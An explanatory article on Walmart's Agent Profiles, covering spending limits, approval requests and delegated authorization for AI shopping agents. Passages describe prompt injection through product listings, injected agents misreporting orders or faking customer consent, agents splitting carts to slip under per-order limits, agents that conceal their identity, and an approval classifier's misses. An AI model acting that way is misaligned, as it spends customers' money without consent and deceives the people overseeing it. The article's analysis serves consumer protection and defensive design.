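# Walmart Agent Profiles: spending limits and hidden card numbers for AI shopping agents

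## What Walmart announced in October 2026

Agent Profiles are a feature of Walmart accounts for customers who let AI software shop for them. Each program a customer authorizes has its own entry in the account, with its permissions and a record of its orders. The customer either approves every order or sets a spending limit within which the program can buy without approval. The program never receives the customer's card number.

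The US retailer Walmart announced Agent Profiles on 21 October 2026 in a newsroom post, *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). The post also introduced the Walmart Agent Gateway, a machine-to-machine route by which agents search the shop and buy from it, and a set of terms that agents must follow at Walmart and at Sam's Club, the company's chain of membership warehouses. Walmart promised the profiles "in the next month". By 24 November customers could shop at Walmart through an outside agent, Meta's Muse, and journalists writing that week described the promised controls as part of the service.

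### Shopping agents and the website made for people

An AI shopping agent is software that searches for products, fills a cart and can place an order for a person. It is a type of AI agent, a class of programs that AFP explained to general readers in The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent carries out a multi-step task for the user. Someone might ask for the ingredients of a lasagne for six, for pickup tonight, and the agent would do the rest, including paying if it has permission. An agent's mistake can therefore cost the user money, while a chatbot's mistake would result in a bad recipe.

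Several such agents reached consumers in the autumn of 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched Muse in September, in the United States and Canada only. AFP cited an analysis by the data firm Sensor Tower that put Muse's downloads above 10 million, but that figure doesn't show how many people shop with it. OpenAI launched always-on agents called Dots in the same month. On the day of Walmart's announcement, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, which works in the background across a user's connected apps and can buy things online with the user's approval. David Bellinger, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, still called shopping by agent "experimental" in a note that Reuters quoted in KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, though he thought Walmart's tools inspired some confidence in it. Walmart acknowledged that the practice "won't be for everyone".

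Walmart already had its own shopping assistant, Sparky, and what it calls conversational commerce integrations with Muse, ChatGPT, Gemini and others. But an agent could use the shop as a customer does only by imitating a person. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) reports Walmart's description of how this worked. The agent signed in with the customer's own credentials and used a browser to follow steps that Walmart had designed for people. It had to search for a product, pick a result, add the item to the cart and check out, reading each new page to work out where to click next. Walmart called the method slow and error-prone and said that agents may get stuck. That is plausible, because a pop-up window or a rearranged page that delays a person by a second or two can stop a program altogether.

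Sharing a login also mixed the agent's purchases with the customer's own in the account, in Walmart's words "without any differentiation". A household could not tell from its order history whether a parent or the agent had chosen a box of diapers.

The first two consequences also imply that the other controls depend on the agent's separate identity, although this is an inference and Walmart did not put it this way. A shop can apply a special rule to an agent's orders only if it can tell them apart from the customer's. As long as the agent signs in as the customer, the shop cannot set a spending limit for the agent alone, and the customer cannot shut the agent out without changing the password.

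### The profile, the gateway and the terms

The Agent Profile supplies that identity. Each agent has its own profile within the customer's existing account, so a customer who uses two agents can give them different permissions and see what each has bought. The customer links the profile by signing in to Walmart, and the agent then acts under its own profile and no longer appears to be the customer.

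The Agent Gateway lets customers shop through an AI agent instead of clicking through web pages in a browser. Сизов (2026) describes how this works for Muse in the Ukrainian article *ШІ агент Muse взявся обслуговувати Чорну п'ятницю Walmart*. The customer types a request in the Muse app, Muse passes it to Walmart, and Walmart returns matching products and helps to build the cart. The arrangement also lets Walmart decide what the agent learns about the customer. According to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026), agents may be able to find a customer's familiar items without access to the broader shopping history. Presumably Walmart would do the matching itself. If the agent requested the customer's usual coffee, Walmart would look it up and send back only that product.

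One common way to build such a connection is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside services and tools. A service that follows the standard lists the operations it offers, such as a product search, and an AI system that also follows it can then call them. Walmart's *From models to agents* names MCP among the protocols that link the company's internal agents, and gives its purpose as "discovery and access".

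Reporters disagreed in October about how far along the gateway was. Reuters, in a story carried by KSL, reported that Walmart "launched" it that day. The story named ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse as examples of assistants the gateway lets in. EconoTimes wrote that Walmart was still preparing it and would begin with a beta, or trial version, for companies and developers. Rijo points to an undated Walmart.com page where agent developers can request access to an early, invitation-only program. These accounts are compatible if Walmart launched the gateway by opening it to applicants. Walmart creates a profile when an agent first shops through the gateway, so customers seem to have no way of getting a profile for an agent that Walmart has not admitted.

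The agent terms are rules for the agents themselves. Rijo writes that Walmart will block agents that break them, while EconoTimes writes only that it may. Walmart calls the terms new in its one-sentence summary of the announcement, but James (2026), in *Walmart welcomes external AI agents*, calls them updated, which would mean that Walmart had some rules for agents before October. Either way, Walmart admits outside shopping agents on the condition that they follow the terms, while Amazon blocks such agents.

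Terms of this kind can deter the maker of a badly behaved agent, but they do less when a third party has misled the agent. In a prompt injection, someone puts text where an agent will read it, and the agent wrongly takes the text as an instruction. For example, a dishonest seller could add a line to a product description that tells shopping agents to put the most expensive version in the cart. A human shopper would ignore the line, but an agent might obey it, and if it has permission to spend, the customer pays. This is one reason for Walmart and the customer to have controls that the agent can't change.

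### The controls in brief

By default, Walmart lets the agent prepare an order but requires the customer to approve it. The customer can also set a spending limit within which the agent may buy without asking first. EconoTimes reports that Walmart may still ask for confirmation of an order within the limit.

Walmart mentioned limits of $50, $100 and $200 as examples. AFP introduced the figures with "such as", EconoTimes called them examples, and Rijo, who quotes the post at length, states that they are not fixed tiers. James likewise writes of a limit that shoppers choose. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) instead presented the figures as the choices, saying that customers could cap an agent "at $50, $100 or $200" or approve every order. Nothing in Walmart's announcement rules out a limit of $30. Walmart did not specify whether the limit covers a single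 order, a day or a month.

The agent's purchases appear separately from the customer's own. The agent has no access to card details and cannot change the payment method. Without the second restriction, an agent could switch a purchase from one stored card to another without knowing either number, for example from a debit card to a credit card with a higher limit.

Customers can revoke an agent's access at any time or delete its profile. If an agent buys something the customer did not want, Walmart refers the customer to its ordinary returns process. Walmart also promised that agents will get the same prices as people and that it will show applicable offers and fees before the purchase. "We price products, not people", it said. The promise addresses the concern that a shop able to recognize agents could charge them more.

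All of these tools come with an ordinary Walmart account. Walmart indicated, in comments reported by Reuters, that customers don't need Walmart+, its paid membership, to use them.

### Launch status in early December 2026

Walmart did not give an exact launch date for Agent Profiles. On 21 October it said they would launch "in the next month", which suggested a date around 21 November. Reuters wrote "next month", which could mean any day in November, and PYMNTS still reported a November launch on 29 October.

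The first sign of a working service came on 24 November, three days before Black Friday, the discount day after Thanksgiving. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) reported that Walmart customers "can now use" Muse to find deals through the Agent Gateway. Tom's Guide published a guide for shoppers, *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping*, a day later. On their own, these articles would show only that the gateway was in use, since an agent could search for discounts through it without being able to buy anything.

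Two further accounts connect the service for Muse with Agent Profiles. Сизов, writing on 26 November, reports that shoppers can set spending limits, require approval before a purchase, review the agent's orders and delete its profile at any time. These controls match the ones announced in October, and the term "profile" is also the same. AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), a digest of other outlets' coverage, states explicitly, citing The Verge, that Muse makes purchases through Agent Profiles. A digest is weak evidence by itself, but this one agrees with Сизов's detailed description, and both fit Walmart's own timetable. It is therefore reasonable to treat Agent Profiles as live for Muse from about 24 November, some five weeks after the announcement.

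Less information is available about other agents. Сизов writes that Walmart plans to open the gateway to more developers and AI platforms, and that Muse may eventually be only one of several assistants able to shop there. This suggests that it was the only one in late November. Reuters named ChatGPT and Gemini as examples in October. Both have older integrations with Walmart, but an integration that helps people find products does not necessarily include a profile, a spending limit or a separate order record.

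The November accounts are also less detailed than the October ones. They confirm the spending limit, the approval, the review of orders and the deletion of a profile, and they add that Muse gets no access to the customer's Walmart purchase history. The approval by default, the occasional extra confirmation and the ban on changing payment methods come from Walmart's October announcement, made before any customer had used the feature, and the working version may differ.

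## Connecting an agent to a Walmart account

A customer starts the connection in the agent's app. According to the steps Rijo reproduces from Walmart's announcement, Walmart automatically creates an Agent Profile the first time the agent shops through the Agent Gateway. The customer then signs in to Walmart, which authorizes the agent and links the profile to the account.

Customers do not create the profile by hand, so they may find nothing to switch on in their Walmart account settings before they have used an agent.

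Walmart compares a profile to "adding someone as a cardholder on your credit card", because in both cases the account holder can set a limit and see what the other party buys. But the agent has less access than an additional cardholder, who can use the card at any shop that accepts it. The agent's permission works only at Walmart and Sam's Club, and it has no card number.

Customers could link a Walmart account to an AI assistant before Agent Profiles existed. In January, Walmart (2026) announced a connection with Google's Gemini. Walmart would recommend products to linked customers based on their past online and in-store purchases, and would combine orders begun in Gemini with items already in their carts. An Agent Profile instead keeps the assistant's shopping separate from the customer's own. A customer who linked Gemini may not have given it a profile.

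### Permission without a password

In delegated authorization, a person gives software limited, revocable permission to act on an account without sharing the password. The usual method is OAuth 2.0, an open standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2012. People use it when they let a scheduling app read their Google calendar.

At a shop, the agent's app would open the shop's sign-in page and pass along its own identifier and a list of the permissions it wants, which OAuth calls scopes. One scope might cover searching for products and another placing orders. The customer would sign in on that page, and the shop would show the app's name and the scopes and ask for consent. If the customer agreed, the shop would send the app a one-time code. The app would exchange the code for an access token, a string that proves it has permission, and attach the token to every later request.

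The app first receives a code instead of the token because the code travels through the customer's browser, where other software might intercept it. The app then exchanges the code for the token over a direct connection to the shop. To do this, it must prove that it is the same app that began the exchange, so a thief who has only the code can do little with it.

The shop checks the token on each request. If the scopes cover only searching and ordering, a request to read past orders fails, even if a prompt injection misled the agent into making it. Access tokens usually expire, often after about an hour, and the app then uses a longer-lived refresh token to get a new one. The customer can also revoke the permission, but this sometimes takes effect with a delay, because some services accept any unexpired token with a valid signature without checking whether the customer has revoked it. A shorter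 token lifetime limits that delay.

*Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway* (Сизов, 2026) describes the gateway as an MCP server, a service that AI systems reach through the Model Context Protocol. MCP has had its own authorization specification since 2025, which builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft that tidies up the older standard. The specification requires each server to reject any token that the agent obtained for a different server. Without this rule, a dishonest recipe service connected to the same agent could take a token it had received and try it at Walmart.

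The specification leaves authorization optional, however, and Walmart's public description of the sign-in covers only the customer's side, omitting the standard used, the scopes and the token lifetime. Walmart probably uses OAuth or something close to it, since the customer signs in with Walmart and can later withdraw permission from a single agent. Developers in the invitation-only beta presumably have the details. The token lifetime matters most to customers because it determines whether an agent connected in November could still buy things the following summer without a new sign-in.

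An agent that has the customer's password faces none of these restrictions. It can reach everything in the account that the customer can, including past orders, saved addresses and the page for changing the payment method. The password does not expire by itself. If the agent's maker loses it in a breach, the thief can also try it on other sites, since many people reuse passwords. A stolen token is dangerous too, because in most systems anyone who holds it can use it. But it would work only at Walmart, within its scopes, and until it expired or the customer revoked it.

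Signing in with Walmart protects the password only if the page really is Walmart's. The customer arrives there from another company's app, and a dishonest app could display a fake page. OAuth's guidance for mobile apps is to open the sign-in page in the phone's ordinary browser, because an app can read what a user types into a web page displayed inside it. A password manager also helps, because it will not offer to fill in the Walmart password at the wrong address.

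### What the agent learns about the customer

Walmart says it will find a customer's regular sourdough or favorite milk for the agent "without sharing the customer's broader shopping history" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*). According to AiSeek, Muse also cannot see the customer's other personal information at Walmart.

The agent still learns something from each answer. If it asks for the usual bread and Walmart returns a gluten-free loaf, the agent learns part of the purchase history and gets a hint about someone's health. One such fact matters little, but an agent that asked for the customer's usual diapers, cat food and blood glucose strips could piece together much of the history that Walmart withholds. An empty result would be informative too, since a household with no usual diapers probably has no baby.

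Walmart could make this harder by capping the number of such lookups, excluding health products from them, or placing the usual product at the top of the ordinary search results without marking it as usual. The last method offers limited protection, because an agent with many users could compare the order of one customer's results with everyone else's. Walmart has not described any such measures. Recommendations based on past purchases, like those planned for linked Gemini accounts, raise the same problem wherever the assistant can read them, since a recommendation for puppy food suggests that the customer has a puppy.

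An agent learns much about a customer from the shopping requests themselves. Someone may ask for a dinner for six, one of them allergic to nuts, on a budget of $40. The company that runs the agent then knows about the allergy, the budget and the number of guests, along with every product the customer considered and turned down. An agent that arranges a pickup also learns roughly where the customer lives, since stock and pickup times depend on the store. Walmart's limits on sharing its own data don't cover this information. The company's use of it is governed by its privacy policy and the law.

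### The agent terms

The Verge reported Walmart's main rules for agents. Agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends". They may access only the information they need for the task, and they may not change the customer's payment method. Walmart will block agents that break the rules.

Walmart can enforce some of these rules with software, but the rest depend on the agent's maker. The ban on changing the payment method is the easiest to enforce, because an agent can use only the operations that the gateway offers and Walmart can leave that one out. EconoTimes reports that agents will not be *able* to change payment methods, which suggests that Walmart blocks the change in software rather than relying on the agent's maker to comply.

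Walmart can only partly enforce the rule on data. It decides what it sends and can refuse a request for the full order history. But it cannot easily judge whether a particular lookup was necessary, because it does not see the conversation that led to it. Once Walmart has sent the information, it also has no technical way to stop the agent's maker from keeping it or combining it with other data about the same person.

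It is even harder for Walmart to check whether an agent stays within the shopper's intentions. Suppose a customer asks for a cheap printer and the agent buys one for $90 when a suitable model costs $55. Walmart receives a valid order from an authorized agent. If the customer has to approve the order, they can refuse it. If they have set a limit of $100, the order goes through, because Walmart's software enforces only the amount. Even a conscientious maker may struggle to follow the rule. When the usual milk is sold out, some customers want the nearest substitute and others want no milk, and few will have told the agent which they prefer.

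Walmart may notice a bad agent later, for example if customers return its purchases unusually often. It can then block the agent, a serious threat to a company that wants its assistant to shop at the largest US retailer. But blocking comes after the harm and would also cut off every customer the agent serves well, so Walmart may hesitate to block a popular agent over a modest number of bad orders.

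### Agents outside the gateway

All of the customer's controls belong to the profile, and Walmart creates a profile only when an agent uses the gateway. A browser agent, which operates a web browser for its user, can still sign in to Walmart's website with the customer's login. It then has no profile, so Walmart applies no spending limit, requests no approval and keeps no separate record of its purchases. The agent may have safeguards of its own, such as asking the user before it pays, but those depend on its maker.

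A customer could limit Muse to $50 while a browser agent shops on the same account with no limit. Removing Muse's profile would not affect the browser agent, and it might not shut out Muse either if the customer had also given Muse the website login. Customers who have ever shared their password with an agent should change it when they set up a profile, and sign the account out on other devices if Walmart offers that option.

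Walmart can apply its rules to such an agent only if it detects the agent. Some agents identify themselves in the short description that a browser sends with every request. For the others, a website has to look for signs such as implausibly fast clicks or a connection from a data center. These signs are weak when the agent runs in the customer's own browser, because it shares the customer's internet connection and open session. A site that reacts too readily to these signs will also block people, such as those whose clicks look unusual because they navigate by keyboard or with a screen reader.

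According to Rijo, Walmart will block agents from its site if they break the terms, which suggests that the terms cover browser agents as well as those in the gateway. Walmart also seems to rely partly on convenience, since the gateway should be faster and more reliable than the website. A maker whose agent Walmart admits therefore has little reason to keep using the browser. Makers that Walmart has not admitted, or that don't want Walmart to recognize their agents, still have a reason to use it.

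### Why Amazon blocks agents and Home Depot wants them to identify themselves

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose browser Comet contains an agent, is about this problem of recognizing agents. On 31 October 2025 Amazon's lawyers sent Perplexity a letter. According to EconoTimes, it accused Perplexity of covertly using Comet's agent in Amazon's store and demanded that the company stop doing so and identify its agents. Amazon sued the following month, alleging that Perplexity had taken steps to "conceal" the agents so they could keep using the site without authorization. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity from accessing Amazon's website through Comet while the case continued. The order applied only to Perplexity and did not decide who was right.

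Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026 on its own authority. According to the AFP report in The Straits Times, users who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that unauthorized AI agents violate Amazon's conditions of use, and Amazon has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI. In the statement that Sunil summarizes, Amazon gave three reasons: it had unsuccessfully asked Meta to leave Amazon out of the service, Meta had not obtained permission for Muse to use the site, and Muse did not identify itself while browsing. Huxiu's *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026) reports that Amazon also considers outside shopping agents not good enough yet and no more convenient than its own site.

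The analysts whom Huxiu cites see a commercial motive. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, largely from brands and sellers paying for prominent places in its search results and recommendations. Shoppers may never see those ads if an agent compares products in its own app and sends Amazon only the final choice. Neil Saunders of the consultancy GlobalData thinks Amazon is protecting its closed ecosystem and worries about its advertising, but could change its mind if outside agents came to influence a large share of purchases. Greg Buzek, president of the research firm IHL Group, thinks Amazon fears gradually losing knowledge about its customers more than losing any single order. He argues that Muse can read Amazon's prices and descriptions without Amazon learning who is shopping, what the person wants or why one product was chosen.

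The two explanations are compatible. An agent that hides its identity is a problem for any shop that has to deal with fraud and disputed orders, and Amazon would have this problem even if it sold no advertising. But Amazon also promotes its own AI tools, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me. A concern about identification alone would not lead it to ask Meta to leave Amazon out, because it could have asked Meta to make Muse identify itself.

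Walmart's approach recovers part of what Buzek thinks Amazon stands to lose. Because the customer signs in, Walmart knows who is shopping, and it sees the searches that the agent sends. It does not see the comparison with other shops, which happens in the agent's app. Huxiu says Walmart accepts this because it wants to be present wherever customers choose to shop. Сизов reports that on the day of the announcement, Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, told a conference in San Francisco that the new tools were preparation for a world in which agents are mainstream.

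A PYMNTS survey found that 80% of merchants expect to pay a fee or commission on sales that agents bring them. A separate PYMNTS report found that only 15% of merchants have product data ready for agents to read, so many smaller shops could not quickly copy Walmart's gateway.

Angie Brown, chief information officer of the US home-improvement chain Home Depot, said the company will admit agents only if they identify both themselves and the customer they act for, according to PYMNTS. This goes further than Amazon's complaint about Muse by also requiring the customer's identity. Home Depot probably wants both so that it can attach the order to the right account, answer the right person when something goes wrong, and keep the knowledge of its customers that Buzek describes. In late October the company was in talks with Meta about how Muse should identify itself and its users.

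## Choosing between approval of each order and a spending limit

Once an agent has a profile, the customer chooses between approving each order and setting a spending limit. Approving each order is the default, which protects people who connect an agent without looking at the settings. But EconoTimes and Sunil both reported this before the launch, so the default may have changed and is worth checking before giving the agent its first task.

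An order within the limit may still need an extra confirmation, but EconoTimes does not say when. Walmart might ask for one when something about the order is unusual, such as a first delivery to a new address, much as card issuers text cardholders about unusual charges. Since customers don't know what triggers the request, they can't rely on it to stop a bad order or assume that an order will go through without it. A request that arrives while they are asleep could delay groceries they wanted by morning.

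### What the approval request shows

Little is public about the approval request. Walmart has promised to display applicable offers and fees before a purchase, so a customer in approval mode should see the full price. EconoTimes, which covers the two settings in some detail, does not report whether the request also lists the items, the seller and the delivery address. It also does not say whether the request appears in Walmart's app, an email or the agent's chat, or whether it expires.

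The seller matters because Walmart's website also lists goods from other companies, and some of them ship their own orders and set their own return rules. An account can also hold several addresses, including the customer's former home, so the address matters too.

Expiry matters because prices and stock change. Suppose a customer gets a request at 9 a.m. to approve a $34 order and approves it at 6 p.m., after one item's price has risen by $5. Walmart could honor the old price, cancel the request or send a new one, but it should not charge $39 when the customer approved $34. The agent also should not be able to change the cart after approval, since the customer could then be charged for items they didn't approve.

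A customer can learn much of this from one cheap order, such as toothpaste for store pickup, by reading the request closely before confirming it.

### What approval can catch and what it costs

A spending limit restricts only the amount, so it would allow a $28 water filter that doesn't fit the customer's refrigerator, a child's jacket in last year's size, or the right jacket sent by mistake to an aunt who once received a birthday present from the customer. A person who reads each approval request has a chance to stop all three orders.

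Shoppers are more likely to catch some mistakes than others when they approve an order. Most people know their own address and their child's size, but few know the model number of their refrigerator's filter. Approval also doesn't reveal a cheaper product that the agent overlooked, because the request covers only what the agent chose.

At a minute each, reading the approval requests for two orders a week takes less than two hours a year. The delay is often a greater nuisance. An agent that works in the background may fill a cart at 2 a.m., and by the time the customer wakes up, a sale may have ended or the last convenient pickup slot may have gone. The agent still saves the customer the work of searching and filling the cart, but it can't place the order until the customer is free to approve it.

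### Why it matters who displays the request

An agent that describes its own order when asking for approval may repeat a mistake it made in the order. Suppose a customer asks for a dozen eggs and the agent puts a dozen cartons in the cart. If the agent then asks whether to order "the dozen eggs", the customer will say yes. Walmart can instead build the approval request from the order it has received, so the customer would see 12 cartons for about $43.

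The difference is larger if someone has misled the agent with a prompt injection. The agent could then describe a harmless order to the customer while submitting a different one, or falsely tell Walmart that the customer had agreed. Sending the approval request directly from Walmart to the customer prevents both.

Walmart requires the approval, but the request could appear either in the agent's app or on one of Walmart's own pages. The Model Context Protocol, on which the gateway runs, allows both. If the app shows the request, the customer depends on it to do so accurately and to return the customer's real answer. A page or notification from Walmart avoids that dependence, but an agent that also controls a browser in which the customer is signed in to Walmart might be able to press the approval button itself. This is another reason not to give the same agent both a profile and the website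 login.

Some agents, including Anthropic's Claude Duet, have their own approval step. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, reports that Duet's approval request shows the proposed action, its destination and its content. Every payment needs approval, even in background routines. Anthropic keeps the approval request outside the AI model, so an instruction hidden in a web page can't be used to grant approval. A separate automated check, also outside the model, assesses whether each action matches the user's intent.

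An agent's maker can therefore build an approval request that the agent cannot tamper with. But the customer has to trust each maker to do so, and makers take different approaches. Anthropic's own rules vary by product, and it lists purchases among the actions that Claude cannot take at all in Chrome, where Claude works in the user's browser. Walmart's request would apply to every agent in the gateway, however carefully the maker built the agent.

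If Duet joined the gateway, a customer who gave it a $100 limit at Walmart would still have to approve each payment in Duet. In approval mode, the customer might have to confirm every order twice. The two requests could catch different mistakes. Duet has the conversation in which the customer asked for unscented detergent, so its automated check could flag a scented one in the cart. Walmart has the details of what it is about to ship and charge for. But the same person answers both requests, and someone who has just confirmed an order in one app is unlikely to study it again in another.

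### Whether people read approval requests

Writing about Duet, Anthropic warned, "Too many requests teach people to tap through them" (quoted by Pogorelec). This problem is known as approval fatigue, and most of the available figures on it come from programming.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic cites the figure to explain why people stop paying close attention, but the figure alone does not prove that they do, because careful users would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. A test of attention would have to include requests that people should refuse and count how many they accept.

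A browser game published by the company ScaleX did roughly that by having players approve or deny commands proposed by an AI agent. The AI Marketing Collective, a newsletter, reports that over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three. About 45% of the time, players also blocked a harmless command that deletes a folder of generated files. The players had chosen to take part and were under artificial time pressure, and the game's author does not call it a study. The newsletter contrasts their 66.3% accuracy with a figure of 13.6% that Anthropic published two days later. Because the two figures are so far apart, they support only the general point that people miss many bad requests.

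To reduce how often its programming agent asks users for approval, Anthropic built an "auto mode", in which a classifier, a second AI system that sorts actions as safe or dangerous, decides most cases in place of the user. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The company considers auto mode a large improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the company made auto mode the default for several groups of paying users from 14 August 2026.

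Two months later the same company released Duet and required approval of every payment. The two decisions are consistent because a shopping agent requests approval perhaps twice a week, each time for a purchase, while a programming agent may request it dozens of times in an afternoon, often for changes that the user can undo with a keystroke.

For the same reason, the figures from programming probably overstate how carelessly people would approve purchases. Shoppers would get fewer requests, so they would tire less, and an unfamiliar brand of coffee is easier to spot than a dangerous option in a line of code. But a grocery order may contain 40 products, and one wrong item is easy to miss. Mistakes may also be rare. If an agent got one order in 50 wrong, a customer who placed two orders a week would get a wrong one about every six months, after dozens of correct ones. Few people would still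 be reading closely by then. Neither Anthropic's acceptance figure nor the game measured purchases, so the size of the effect on shopping is a guess.

The error in Anthropic's classifier applies more directly here because it concerns what an instruction means. A customer who tells an agent to "restock the kitchen" has agreed to flour and coffee but may not have agreed to a new toaster. The classifier misjudged this sort of question, and a spending limit doesn't resolve it either.

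### What shoppers say they want to delegate

Most shoppers seem to want AI's help with a purchase more than they want to hand it over. In a 2026 survey of US consumers by the research firm Gartner, reported by Huxiu, only 11% were willing to let AI make the purchase decision even for low-risk everyday goods. More were willing to let it narrow down their options for such goods (31%) or compare electronics (28%). Gartner analyst Kate Muhl concluded that people want AI to find information, compare prices and discover deals, but want to make the decision themselves.

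An earlier survey had similar results. Walmart (2025), presenting its *Retail Rewired Report*, found that 46% of respondents were somewhat or very unlikely to let a digital assistant or agent handle an entire shopping trip, and concluded that shoppers "want to be the ones clicking 'buy'". The survey predates Muse and Duet, so most respondents had probably never tried shopping this way.

These results favor approval mode, but they don't measure how many people would accept a spending limit. Gartner asked about who decides on a purchase. A customer who tells an agent to reorder the same dishwasher tablets every month has already decided what to buy and delegates only the checkout. Some of the 89% who did not want AI to decide might be happy with that.

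The type of product also matters, although the evidence on food conflicts. Luca Cian, a business professor at the University of Virginia, found that people trust AI recommendations more for practical goods such as paper towels, food and cleaning products than for clothes and other matters of taste, according to Huxiu. Walmart's respondents were also more comfortable with an assistant for household essentials, but they were wary of one for food and groceries, which Walmart grouped with furniture. The results may differ because "food" includes both canned tomatoes, which are the same every time, and avocados, which shoppers need to check for ripeness.

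A second Gartner survey suggests that many people would gain little from a spending limit at present. Among recent users of AI shopping tools, 54% felt they had to recheck all the information the tools gave them, and 62% thought the information had wasted their time. For someone who would check the product, price and delivery date anyway, approving each order adds almost no work.

### Weekly groceries and a one-off television

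A household might buy much the same groceries every week for about $85. Walmart (2025) expected agents to be particularly useful for essentials like these because people buy them at regular intervals. A speaker in Walmart's *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026), a transcript of a talk to investors, called such purchases "chores" that AI could put on autopilot. Under Walmart's more cautious first plan in 2025, its own assistant, Sparky, would assemble a weekly order of essentials and place it after the customer approved it (Fortune, 2025).

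A spending limit suits this order once the agent has proved reliable. The household has already chosen the products, the total hardly changes, and a typical mistake is minor, such as the wrong yogurt. The customer could keep approval mode for the first four or five weeks and note what needs correcting. If the agent keeps choosing large eggs when the family wants medium, one instruction may fix it. After several orders in a row need no changes, the customer can set a limit a little above the usual total. Anyone with a serious food allergy has reason to stay with approval, since a spending limit wouldn't stop a substitute that costs the same but contains nuts.

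Suppose the household also wants a television for around $450. The agent has no earlier order to copy, and two models whose names differ by one letter may have different screens. The seller may be an outside company, and returning a 55-inch television is much more work than throwing away a yogurt. Approval suits this purchase because checking the model number, seller, delivery address and final price takes about a minute, which is little effort compared with fixing a mistake, and the customer only has to do it once every several years.

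One agent may both buy groceries and shop for a television. Its grocery limit would block the television, but the agent could still buy a $40 wall mount or a $25 cable without approval. The customer can switch the profile to approval until the television arrives, or use a second agent, whose separate profile can stay in approval mode. A simpler option is for the agent to compare televisions and the customer to buy the chosen one in Walmart's app, which is close to what most people in the surveys seem to want.

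## Choosing the amount of the spending limit

A customer who sets a $100 limit needs to know whether it applies to each order, each day, each month, or all of the agent's spending until the customer sets a new limit. Walmart did not specify this in its October announcement, as Rijo pointed out the next day, and reports of the November launch did not clarify it.

KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping* gives the launch instructions as The Verge reproduced them. The customer signs in to Walmart, then chooses a spending limit when first adding something to the cart in Muse. The instructions don't give a time period for the limit. The screen for entering the amount may give one, so it is worth reading before choosing a number.

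The customer picks the amount on that screen during a first purchase, before the agent has a track record. Someone who connects Muse to buy a $450 television on Black Friday might enter $500 to get the order through, and the agent would still have $500 to spend when it starts buying groceries in December. KBY Technologies worries most about a limit that a customer sets once and then forgets.

### Evidence for a per-order or a monthly limit

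Walmart compares an agent to an additional cardholder, which suggests a monthly limit. Card issuers that let the main cardholder cap spending on someone else's card usually cap the total for a billing period, because a cap on each purchase would not limit the monthly bill.

Walmart's example amounts suggest that the limit applies to each order. A household that spends $85 a week on groceries would use up $200, the largest example, in a little over two weeks, so it would be too small as a monthly limit. The other setting has the customer approve each order, and someone who switches from it to a $100 limit could reasonably expect the limit to apply to each order too.

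Walmart already has software for both per-order and monthly limits. Walmart Business, its service for companies and institutions, lets an administrator restrict what each buyer spends. A guide from Austin Peay State University tells its buyers to check a transaction limit and a monthly limit, which resets on the first of the month. *Spend Limits*, an unofficial copy of a Walmart Business help page, explains that the transaction limit applies to each order and the monthly limit to several orders together. Walmart could have reused either or both for Agent Profiles, but we can't tell from the business service which it chose.

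Walmart may handle an order above an Agent Profile's limit the way Walmart Business does, by holding it until the administrator approves or declines it and canceling it if nobody responds in time. If so, a customer who sets the limit too low only has to approve an occasional order. If Walmart instead rejects the order outright, the agent has to give up, remove something from the cart or look for another way to finish the task.

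### The most an agent could spend

With a limit of L on each order, an agent that places n orders before the customer notices a problem can spend at most n × L. With a budget of B for each day or month, it can spend at most B times the number of days or months in which it buys something before then. With a lifetime budget of B, it can spend at most B in total.

The differences are large. The table shows the worst case for a $100 limit when an agent places four orders a day and the customer notices nothing for three calendar days.

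| The $100 applies to | Most the agent can spend | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| each order | n × L | 12 × $100 = $1,200 |
| each day | B × days | 3 × $100 = $300 |
| each month | B × months | $100, or $200 if a new month begins |
| the life of the profile | B | $100 |

A working agent has no reason to place twelve orders of exactly $100, but a faulty one might come close. If it never receives confirmation of an order, it may treat the order as failed and place it again, and each duplicate would be within a per-order limit.

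Charges of this size can occur on real accounts. WSOC TV's *Shopper says someone ran up $2K Walmart tab in her name* (2026) describes a woman who got back more than $2,000 that she said someone else had spent on groceries through her Walmart account. The report mentions no AI agent, and an agent's spending limit would not restrict a person signed in as the customer.

A budget that resets on a fixed date can let an agent spend twice the limit in a short time. With a $200 monthly limit that resets on the first, an agent could spend $200 on 31 January and another $200 on 1 February. With a daily limit that resets at midnight, the same could happen within a few minutes. A rolling limit avoids this by counting everything the agent bought in the previous 30 days, but customers may find it harder to work out how much remains.

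An agent can get around a per-order limit by splitting a purchase. Under a $100 limit, for example, it could split a $180 cart into two $90 orders. It may do this without bad intent, either to finish its task after Walmart refuses the full order or because the items come from different sellers. The customer then pays $180 without approving anything, possibly with two delivery fees. A single $180 item can't be split, so a per-order limit is better at stopping the purchase of an expensive gadget than at limiting a grocery bill.

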